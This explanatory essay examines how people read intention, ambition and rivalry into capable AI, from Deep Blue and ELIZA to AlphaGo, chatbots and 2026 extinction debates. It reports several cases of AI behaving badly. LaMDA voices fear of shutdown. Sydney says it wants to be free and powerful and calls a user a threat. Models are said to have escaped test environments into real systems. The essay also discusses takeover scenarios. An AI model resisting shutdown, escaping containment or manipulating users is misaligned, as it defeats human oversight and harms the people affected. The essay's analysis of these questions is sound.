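# Seeing intention, ambition and rivalry in capable AI

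## How ability, intention and rivalry differ

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by 3½ points to 2½. No machine had beaten a reigning champion in a match before. The result showed how well Deep Blue could play, but not what sort of thing it was. Kasparov had to guess during the match, and at one point he credited the machine with a human sense of danger, while at another he suspected that a human was behind its play. The first guess is an example of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or motives, to something that is not human. People now make similar guesses about AI systems that write and program, and these guesses influence disputes about whether such systems could want things or turn against us. Deep Blue is a good first case because its builders have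 explained enough about how it worked for us to check Kasparov's guesses.

### The moves that looked like intention

Kasparov had already had a similar experience in February 1996, in the opening game of an earlier match, when Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for TIME, he wrote that the move looked deeply human to him because the benefit of the sacrifice seemed too distant for a computer to calculate. He later learned that Deep Blue had searched far enough ahead to see that it would recover the pawn six moves later, so in its calculation the move sacrificed nothing. Kasparov found this reassuring, worked out what the program gave weight to, and won that match 4–2.

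In the first game of the 1997 rematch, Kasparov was winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move, which lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, told Foo in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chip, writes in *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, that the program had selected a different rook move, to f5. He attributes the error to a bug in how the software handled its time limit, which had already led to the loss of a pawn in a training game. Joe Hoane, the programmer, fixed the bug on the night of the Kasparov game.

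Hardly anyone disputes the bug, but people disagree about how it affected Kasparov. In *The Signal and the Noise*, the statistician Nate Silver proposed that Kasparov took the senseless rook move as a sign of enormous depth, as if the machine had seen its own checkmate twenty or more moves ahead, and that this overestimate wrecked his play from then on. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, repeats this account, but Kasparov rejects it. According to Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, his book *Deep Thinking* describes the move as one of the inexplicable things computers do when they are losing. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo the same. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, came to accept the bug but calls the psychological part speculation, and has never seen Kasparov make any such statement. Kasparov is not a neutral witness to his own state of mind,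 but Silver's version rests on inference from how he played afterwards.

The evidence for game two is stronger, because Kasparov wrote about it within weeks. He expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6, where he believed it would win a pawn, and computers then were notorious for grabbing material. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns (move 36) and then moved a bishop to e4 (move 37). In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, also for TIME, Kasparov wrote that the machine had turned down a short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". During the match he had spoken of the "hand of God", an allusion to the footballer Diego Maradona's handball goal, and so to cheating. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* links that phrase to move 36, whereas Hyatt says the dispute was about move 37. Kasparov told the New York Times, in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*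 (1997), "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

Kasparov then resigned a position that he could have drawn, according to analysis his friends showed him the next morning. Deep Blue had put its king on the wrong square. He wrote that he did not look for a draw because he assumed the machine would not have allowed one.

Retellings often confuse the two games. TIME, for example, suggested that the bug might explain the move that led Kasparov to allege foul play, but that move came in game two, after Hoane had fixed the bug.

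### Four claims

Someone watching Deep Blue play might conclude any of the following:

1. The system can do X.
2. It acts towards an aim.
3. It has human-like motives.
4. It is competing with us.

The evidence for ability is performance, and even here Kasparov inferred too much. He concluded from some astonishing moves that the machine would not blunder, and he lost half a point as a result.

An aim is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not the system feels anything. A single move cannot establish an aim. Deep Blue's rook move to d1 could pass for a deep plan, but it served no purpose. A better test is to block the system's route to a result and see whether it finds another. Deep Blue passes this test within a chess game, because its search found moves that favoured its own side whatever Kasparov played. But its ability did not determine its aim. If the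 sign on its scoring of positions were reversed, the same chips with the same chess knowledge would search just as efficiently for ways to lose. The aim was also limited. In 1996 Kasparov did well by giving the computer nothing concrete to calculate towards, and its play drifted.

Human-like motives are drives such as ambition, pride, fear of death or desire for status. Evidence for them has to concern why a player pursues an aim, and the natural place to look is outside the task. A proud player sulks after a loss, presses harder against a hated opponent, and wants a rematch. Kasparov publicly demanded one after losing to Deep Blue. IBM's team felt that it had reached its goal and moved on to other research, as Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. No one has been able to identify a stake that Deep Blue itself had in the matter. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001)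 attribute its success to a search chip, parallel processing, search extensions, an evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games, none of which seems to involve pride.

Finally, competition is a relation between two parties over something they cannot both have. The rules of chess create this relation, since one side's win is the other's loss, but only within the game. Kasparov had called the 1996 match "species defining". The Los Angeles Times, in *In the End, Still a Pawn* (1997), replied that little was at stake beyond the thrill for spectators. Kasparov himself named IBM as the party that had wanted so badly to beat him. He complained that the company was player, organiser, arbitrator and sponsor at once, and that it gained in advertising and on the stock market. IBM was therefore a rival in New York with a real interest in the result.

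Rivalry doesn't require a motive. A heater and an air conditioner with different settings will work against each other in the same room. Nor does a motive imply rivalry, since ambitious people make good allies when their ambitions fit ours. Claims about ability, intention and rivalry therefore each need their own evidence. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, distinguishes the factual mistake of ascribing a human trait to a thing that lacks it from the inferential mistake of concluding that the trait is present on too little evidence. Someone who concludes that a machine wants to beat us because it beat the champion makes the inferential mistake, even if some later machine turns out to want that.

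### Three ways to explain one move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of how people predict complicated things, and his examples included chess computers. He described three strategies, which he called stances. All three can be applied to bishop to e4, the 37th move of game two.

To predict the move from the physical stance, one uses the state of the hardware and the laws of physics. Deep Blue consisted of general-purpose processors and special chess chips. Given every voltage in every circuit, one could in principle work out that the machine would print "Be4". Nobody could do this in practice, and the calculation wouldn't teach them anything about chess.

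Taking the design stance means ignoring the voltages and asking what the system's makers built it to do. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, gave each a score, and chose the move that led to the best score against the best replies. In the log Hyatt reproduces for this move, the queen move that Kasparov expected ranked first initially, with a score of 55. About three minutes in, when the search reached one level deeper, that score fell to 32. The bishop move scored 37, so the program switched to it. That drop in score explains the machine's supposed sense of danger. Hyatt's program Crafty, on later hardware, made the same switch within half a minute, and Hyatt concludes that Kasparov was wrong to think the queen move won the pawn.

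The pawn exchange on move 36 has a similar history. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster whom IBM had hired, noticed in practice games that Deep Blue always exchanged pawns too early when this would open a file for a rook. As Benjamin described in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, the remedy was to award points for a rook that stood on the file before it opened. In game two, Deep Blue had both rooks lined up behind its a-pawn by move 25 and made the exchange eleven moves later. The delay looks like patience, but it also fits what Benjamin's correction would produce.

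The intentional stance treats the machine as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. On this view, Deep Blue wants to win and believes that the queen raid would let Black's pieces into the game, so it first shuts them out by placing a bishop in front of Black's central pawn. The stance is useful because a strong player can produce this explanation in seconds, without seeing a log, and use it to guess the next move. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) illustrates the stance with a bird, which we expect to fly off because it "knows" the cat is coming and is "afraid". The stance fails when the system malfunctions. No set of beliefs and desires explains the rook move in game one, and anyone who insists on finding one ends up admiring a plan that did not exist, as Kasparov does in Silver's account.

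Kasparov actually began from the design stance. His whole preparation assumed that computers grab material and misjudge slow positions, and he set traps accordingly. When Deep Blue stepped around one, his model of the design had failed, and he moved at once to a mind: the machine's own or a hidden grandmaster's. But the failure showed only that his model was out of date. IBM had spent fifteen months changing the design. (Psychologists have since studied this jump, from "I can't explain it" to "it meant to", in experiments.)

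Research on mind perception, meaning how far people take something to have a mind, adds another distinction. A survey of 2,040 people, cited by So and colleagues, found two main dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or hunger. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that attributing agency to a system does not commit anyone to attributing experience to it. Kasparov, for example, described his opponent as flexible, quick to change, and "undisturbed and unconcerned about anything going on around it", which attributes a great deal of agency to it and almost no experience. Both dimensions measure what observers attribute to the machine, not what it has.

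### Language models and agents

Deep Blue's engineers could point to the feature that rewarded a waiting rook, but today's large language models don't come with that kind of explanation. A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers train it in two stages. In the first, the program processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that came next. After enough repetitions the model can continue a recipe, a proof or a tyrant's speech about seizing power, since people have written all of these. In the second stage, developers usually start with examples of instructions carried out well, and then use rewards. Human raters, a second model that imitates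 them, or an automatic check (such as running a program's tests) score the model's answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The human text teaches the model to talk about motives, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that talk. The rewards strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that no developer had in mind and no person would have shown.

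An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for thousands of steps, until the task ends. "Agent" here means only that the system takes actions. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits, which leaves open whether it has motives.

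The design stance is weaker for such systems than it was for Deep Blue. Developers know the training procedure, but they can't read off from it what the model learned. In the 2017 interview with Scientific American, Campbell already called neural networks with millions of parameters black boxes, and language models have thousands of times as many. Researchers can interpret only some of what those parameters encode. This makes the intentional stance more tempting but harder to check.

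### Where the four views part

One view holds that ambition is a human trait, and that people who see it in a capable machine are projecting the motives they would have in its place. Another holds that a system with an aim and enough ability can come into conflict with people whether or not it has human-like motives. Critics of human-like language argue that saying "the AI decided" leaves out the people who built and deployed the system. Defenders answer that describing these systems in terms of beliefs and goals is often the best available way to predict what they will do.

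In an interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), Kasparov now says that the danger comes from people, who "still have a monopoly on evil", and that the machine is an amplifier. Whether he is right depends on questions the four views answer differently. They differ on whether training on human text gives a model anything like human motives or only the vocabulary, whether training with rewards can produce aims that nobody chose, and whether conflict takes more than incompatible aims and the ability to act on them. They also differ on whether a description in terms of intentions is true because it predicts well, and whether using it excuses anyone from responsibility.

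## How public discussion has moved between tool and rival

Tool framing describes AI as a passive instrument whose effects are attributable to its makers and users, as when Kasparov calls the machine an amplifier of human purposes. Rival framing describes AI as an actor that competes with humans. Both are as old as electronic computers. Speakers have often had something to gain from one framing or the other, such as sales, investment or freedom from regulation, so their choice of words is weak evidence about what the machine is.

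### Electronic brains

In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator for working out artillery tables. It computed the path of a shell in about twenty seconds, less time than the shell would have taken to land. Newspapers called it an electronic brain. Betty Snyder and Jean Jennings, who had programmed the demonstration by setting switches and plugging in cables, hardly appeared in the coverage.

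Reporters writing about early computers could draw on an older story, in which a creation turns on its maker. A 2026 Prospect essay on AI and extinction traces that story from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose factory-made robots rebel and wipe out humanity. In January 1950 TIME put Harvard's Mark III computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman.

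Scientists objected early to calling computers brains. After Lord Mountbatten spoke of an electronic brain in London in the autumn of 1946, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, wrote to The Times that the term was misleading. He argued that the machine could only follow the instructions people gave it, so people still had to do the thinking. Ada Lovelace had written much the same in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine.

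People who call AI a mere tool still tend to argue that a computer carries out its program step by step, as if this meant that it does only what its programmers foresaw. That description fits ENIAC and every language model, but Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that programmers don't foresee everything a machine does. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, and the teacher of a learning machine would often not know what was going on inside it.

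Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, benefited from the more exciting description. On election night in 1952, UNIVAC predicted from early returns that Eisenhower would win by a landslide. Pundits had expected a close race, so the computer's operators distrusted the forecast, adjusted the program and gave CBS viewers a more cautious prediction. Later that night they admitted on air that the first forecast had been right. Max Woodbury, a statistician, had worked out the method, but people remembered a machine that knew better than the experts.

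Newspapers had attracted readers by calling computers brains, but IBM came to market them as obedient machines. In the 1950s, its researchers wrote programs that played draughts and chess and proved geometry theorems. According to Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), shareholders asked why the company was paying for this research, and its salespeople found that thinking machines frightened customers. Around 1960, IBM wound the research down and began to spread the message that computers do only what they are told.

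### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's text for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply, swapping "you" and "I". If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could answer "What makes you think I hate you". The word "hate" came from the user, and the program had no representation of hatred or of anything else in the world. When it found no keyword, it produced a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

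Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", Weizenbaum explained, you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, attributing to the program an intention it didn't have.

Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked by how far people went in confiding in his conversation program, ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed that a similar program, which they described as a therapeutic tool, could treat hundreds of patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. Users were confiding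 in the kind of program that its promoters offered as equipment, and a hospital that adopted one would have gained from both views of it.

No one took ELIZA for a rival, but it matters here because people confided in it even though it could do almost nothing. Something other than impressive ability led them to do so.

### AlphaGo and the move that looked creative

Computers could not beat the best players of the board game Go until nineteen years after Deep Blue, because Go offers too many moves for the same kind of search. AlphaGo, from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, learned which moves to consider. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. It then had versions of the program play each other and adjusted them to favour moves that led to wins. It also trained a second network to estimate who was winning. During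 a game, AlphaGo's search used both networks to choose which lines of play to explore.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, in Seoul, and won 4–1. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players traditionally considered too high for such a move. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful.

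The remark about humans was more literally true than such remarks usually are. AlphaGo's first network estimated how likely a human was to play each move, and DeepMind's David Silver found that it had given this one a probability of about one in ten thousand. The search selected it anyway. Other moves puzzled spectators because AlphaGo gave away points when it was ahead. It did so because it maximised its estimated chance of winning and took no account of the margin, whereas a person giving away points might be showing courtesy or contempt.

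Lee said in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) that he had thought of the program as merely a machine calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative. He was making a strong claim about AlphaGo's abilities, but he did not say that it wanted anything. He also declined to represent humanity, saying after his third straight loss that the defeat was his own and not humankind's. He won the next game with a move to which AlphaGo had also assigned a one-in-ten-thousand probability. When he retired in 2019, though, he told the Yonhap news agency that even the top player would now face an entity that could not be defeated.

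AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave Google a showcase for its research. Two days after the match, South Korea's government announced an AI fund of a trillion won (about $860 million). In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in July Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", a comparison that framed them as part of a rivalry between countries.

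### Chatbots that talked about what they wanted

Unlike AlphaGo, language models can produce statements about themselves, including about fear and desire. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, was a person. He had taken at face value its statements that it was deeply afraid of being turned off and that this would be exactly like death for it.

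Lemoine had opened the published conversation by saying he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking whether this was true. A program that continues text plausibly tends to go along with such a question. A year earlier, Google had demonstrated the same system talking as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, and nobody had concluded that either had an inner life. LaMDA's testimony therefore loses most of its value as evidence, although this doesn't prove that it felt nothing. Google said that the evidence went against Lemoine, and dismissed him in July. The company had the better argument, although it also had an obvious interest in LaMDA being seen as a product rather than a person.

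The Bing chatbot of February 2023 looked more like a rival. Microsoft had built it on an OpenAI model, under the code name Sydney. In a two-hour conversation, Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. It replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. It later declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. It told another user, who had published its confidential instructions, that he was a threat to its security.

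Microsoft said that very long sessions confused the model and that users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. It limited conversations to five turns. The limit worked quickly, which fits better with a system that was following the direction of a conversation than with one that had a stable ambition to be free. But the limit also ended the long conversations in which people could have seen such an ambition.

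That story involved a real and open rivalry between Microsoft and Google. On the day of the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

### A normal technology or a superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. The letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace them. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company that July.

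Two years later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a careful modern case for seeing AI as a tool in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything. They separate four stages that discussions of AI tend to merge: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. The last stages are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AI will change society only as fast as institutions can adapt, however quickly its abilities improve.

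In their other main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say that what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone doesn't confer it. People decide which permissions a system gets. They can monitor it, restrict its access and build in circuit breakers, as engineers do with other hazardous equipment. The essay treats this control as a choice people have to keep making, so its claim that AI can and should remain a tool is partly a recommendation.

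*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, was published in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own research, its lead over a Chinese competitor shrinks, and officials keep using a system they have reason to distrust. In one of the two endings, that system kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also warned of human extinction that autumn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

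In 2025 both sides expected AI systems to become much more capable, though they differed on how far and how fast. Their main disagreement was about whether ability would turn into power before anyone could stop it. Companies that dislike regulation can use the "normal technology" position, and companies that want investors to believe in enormous products can use the warnings, but neither fact is evidence about which prediction is right.

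### September 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.) Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources".

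That last phrase belongs to rival framing, but most of Coxon's complaint was about people. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarises his explanation of why the work goes on. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but believed someone less careful would get there first if it held back. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and wanted the companies to agree on a slower pace.

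The post caused an uproar because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI systems, or getting them to pursue what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The number is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check it against. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

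Many suspected that the warning was marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The charge is weak against Coxon himself, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, which takes six months, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports. The offering didn't create the belief either, since Axios lists earlier estimates of the risk from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks (10–20%), and Musk (up to 20%). Even a sincere warning can benefit a company, however. Prospect also argues that enthusiasts and prophets of doom alike advertise the technology's awesome power, and so draw attention away from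 harms that don't require superintelligence, such as job losses and the influence of the companies themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and warned that rogue agents acting in swarms might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he also feared that going too slowly would put the "wrong people" in charge of the technology, as NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both endorsed his call for a slowdown. Any company that slows down alone risks letting a competitor pass it, as Zee News' *It could kill us all by 2030* notes, so agreement between competitors means little until it binds all of them.

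On 22 September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He said that whoever won super intelligence would win. Outlets transcribed the speech differently, and in one version he added, "That's the group that wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Trump also claimed a large lead over China and refused to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump at UN*).

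Trump's speech renamed AI "super intelligence" and treated it as a thing to own, although no machine had done anything new that week. He also mocked people who say "that robots are going to attack us". The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that leaders of more than twenty countries, not including those of the United States or China, had just urged binding safety measures. Trump's description of AI supported an argument against regulation, and American AI companies stood to gain if that argument succeeded.

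### Three contests called a race

"Race" means something different in each of these statements. Coxon's race is between companies competing for customers, researchers and investors. Trump's is between states seeking military and economic advantage. Lee Sedol competed against a machine, and people who fear superintelligence expect another contest of that kind, with higher stakes.

There is plenty of evidence of rivalry between AI companies and between the US and China. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and both wanted to stay ahead of Chinese companies. The US government also wanted them to stay ahead. But two manufacturers can compete to sell a better refrigerator without the refrigerator having any stake in the result. Showing that people are in a contest with AI systems would require evidence that those systems work towards outcomes people want to prevent.

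The contests do affect each other. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He is predicting that rivalry between companies makes loss of control more likely, which is plausible even if the machine feels no rivalry.

The slogans also conflict. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" is true only if the winner can control the superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, expects people who build superintelligence without much better alignment to lose control of it permanently. If he is right, the country that builds it first wins nothing. The contest between states thus makes sense only if AI stays a tool, even when politicians describe it in terms that suggest something greater.

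### Whose ambition is it?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that technologists were describing themselves when they warned about AI. His BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is designed to pick strawberries and keeps improving until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, destroying civilisation in the process. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but many technologists find it plausible because they know technology companies that pursue one goal regardless of the consequences and try to destroy all competition. In his view, corporations lack insight, which he described as the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing, and executives who have spent their careers in them imagine that a superior intelligence would lack it too.

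He thought the fear was probably genuine. In his view it reflected an inability to conceive of moderation as a virtue.

Mark O'Connell revived a similar argument in The Irish Times during the Coxon debate. He has long read the AI apocalypse as a metaphor for unrestrained capitalism. In his reading, the AI industry itself is the machine that turns everything into paper clips, an example the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous.

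Chiang may be right about why a belief is popular with a certain group, but the belief could still be true. His comparison with corporations also undercuts the reassurance some readers may take from it. A company can damage a river without feeling greed if its structure rewards profit and takes no account of the damage. If that is a fair description, relentless pursuit of a goal does not depend on human feelings, and one would have to examine how developers train AI systems before ruling it out in those systems.

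Still, Chiang gives a good reason to discount the impression that AI systems are ambitious. Nadella wanted to make Google "dance" and Trump wants to beat China, and their ambitions show up in most of what the public hears about AI. A reader who absorbs years of that talk may well come to think of the systems themselves as ambitious, whether or not they have aims of their own.

### What people say AI is like

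Speeches and headlines come from a small number of people, but for *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. They asked each person to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". After removing answers that looked like ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty.

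The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). "Thief" accounted for 57 answers, or 0.5%. None of the twenty groups is "rival" or "opponent". "Thief" is the closest, because some of its answers mention stolen jobs, and a few answers in the robot group mention the Terminator. However, respondents were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and someone who fears AI might still answer that it works like a calculator.

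Cheng and colleagues measured anthropomorphism by replacing "AI" in each sentence with "he" or "she" and with "it", then using a language model to compare how probable the versions were. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. They measured warmth and competence by comparing each answer's meaning with lists of words that psychologists associate with those qualities. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of AI as a friend, teacher or assistant became more common, and those of AI as a computer or search engine became less common. The share of metaphors that described AI simply as a tool showed no significant trend.

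The scoring is crude, since it counted as warm an answer that compares AI to a dog that can be loving but may suddenly bite. Each trend also rests on twelve monthly averages from different people, so nobody can say what caused it. Even so, perceived human-likeness rose while perceived competence fell, and the two had a slightly negative correlation across individual answers. This counts against the simple explanation that people see a mind in AI because AI is impressive. People who described AI as more human mostly described it as friendlier too.

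### Swings in the news, steadier opinions

By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the debate roughly once a year since the 2023 letter. That describes the news well, but public opinion has moved differently. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern seems to have risen once and then held steady, including during the months when the metaphors collected by Cheng and colleagues grew warmer.

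In 1963 Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, asked about 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. His results, published in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970), showed two separate attitudes, one to the computer as a beneficial tool and another to the computer as an awesome thinking machine that threatened human uniqueness. The two attitudes were only weakly related, so a person could easily hold both. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found a similar mixture in thirty years of New York Times coverage, which was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic even as worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years (*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

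The two framings mostly coexist, and which one gets the headlines depends on events. The newest polls show considerable fear. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September, the month of Coxon's resignation and Trump's speech, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026), which compares five surveys, reports that figure. The question doesn't show how many of the 73% see AI as a competitor with ambitions of its own. Some may fear it as a tool, for example because they expect terrorists to use it to design a virus.

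## The view that ambition is a human trait projected onto machines

Many people who take AI's abilities seriously still think it absurd to expect a machine to crave power. In their view, those who expect this are projecting their own motives onto the machine. Their argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching ends, whatever those ends happen to be.
2. Dominance and ambition are ends of a particular kind, which natural selection gave to some social animals because they helped those animals leave offspring.
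3. People build and train AI systems, and no struggle to survive and breed has shaped them.
4. Greater ability therefore gives no reason to expect an AI system to be ambitious.

### The people who make the argument

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued this for more than ten years. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that stories of machine takeover project an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), extracted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he blamed the fear on a picture of intelligence that owes more to "a Nietzschean will to power" than to science. HeQoffered a half-joking counterexample, writing that evolution has already produced a highly advanced intelligence with no urge to conquer, namely women. In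 2023 he complained, in remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, that discussions of AI and extinction had lost touch with evolutionary biology and cognitive psychology.

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He repeated that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, such as one in which a machine uses our bodies as raw material for paper clips. According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he thinks these scenarios confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate.

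The paper-clip machine is a poor example of that confusion. Nick Bostrom gave it no human motives, and it takes people apart only because they contain useful atoms. Pinker's better objection, in *Enlightenment Now*, was that a machine clever enough to do this would be clever enough to understand that nobody wanted it to. That is probably true. Language models understand requests far better than the machines in older thought experiments, which took instructions literally. But understanding what someone wants is different from being disposed to do it, and Pinker himself insists that being smart and wanting something are separate.

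Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made an evolutionary argument for this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They trace the fear of AI to our primate ancestors, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and so reproduce, which led us to equate intelligence with dominance. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, which helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't create the drive to dominate. Since AI systems never went through natural selection, Zador and LeCun argue, they had no need for a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

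Jerry Kaplan, who earned his doctorate in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, dismisses as nonsense the fear that AI systems will "come alive and realise they're being exploited" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). His 2026 essay in Persuasion lists the belief that AI systems will "grow their own goals" among the mistaken assumptions of people who expect doom. He expects even a superintelligent AI to sit waiting for input, because its makers designed it to do that.

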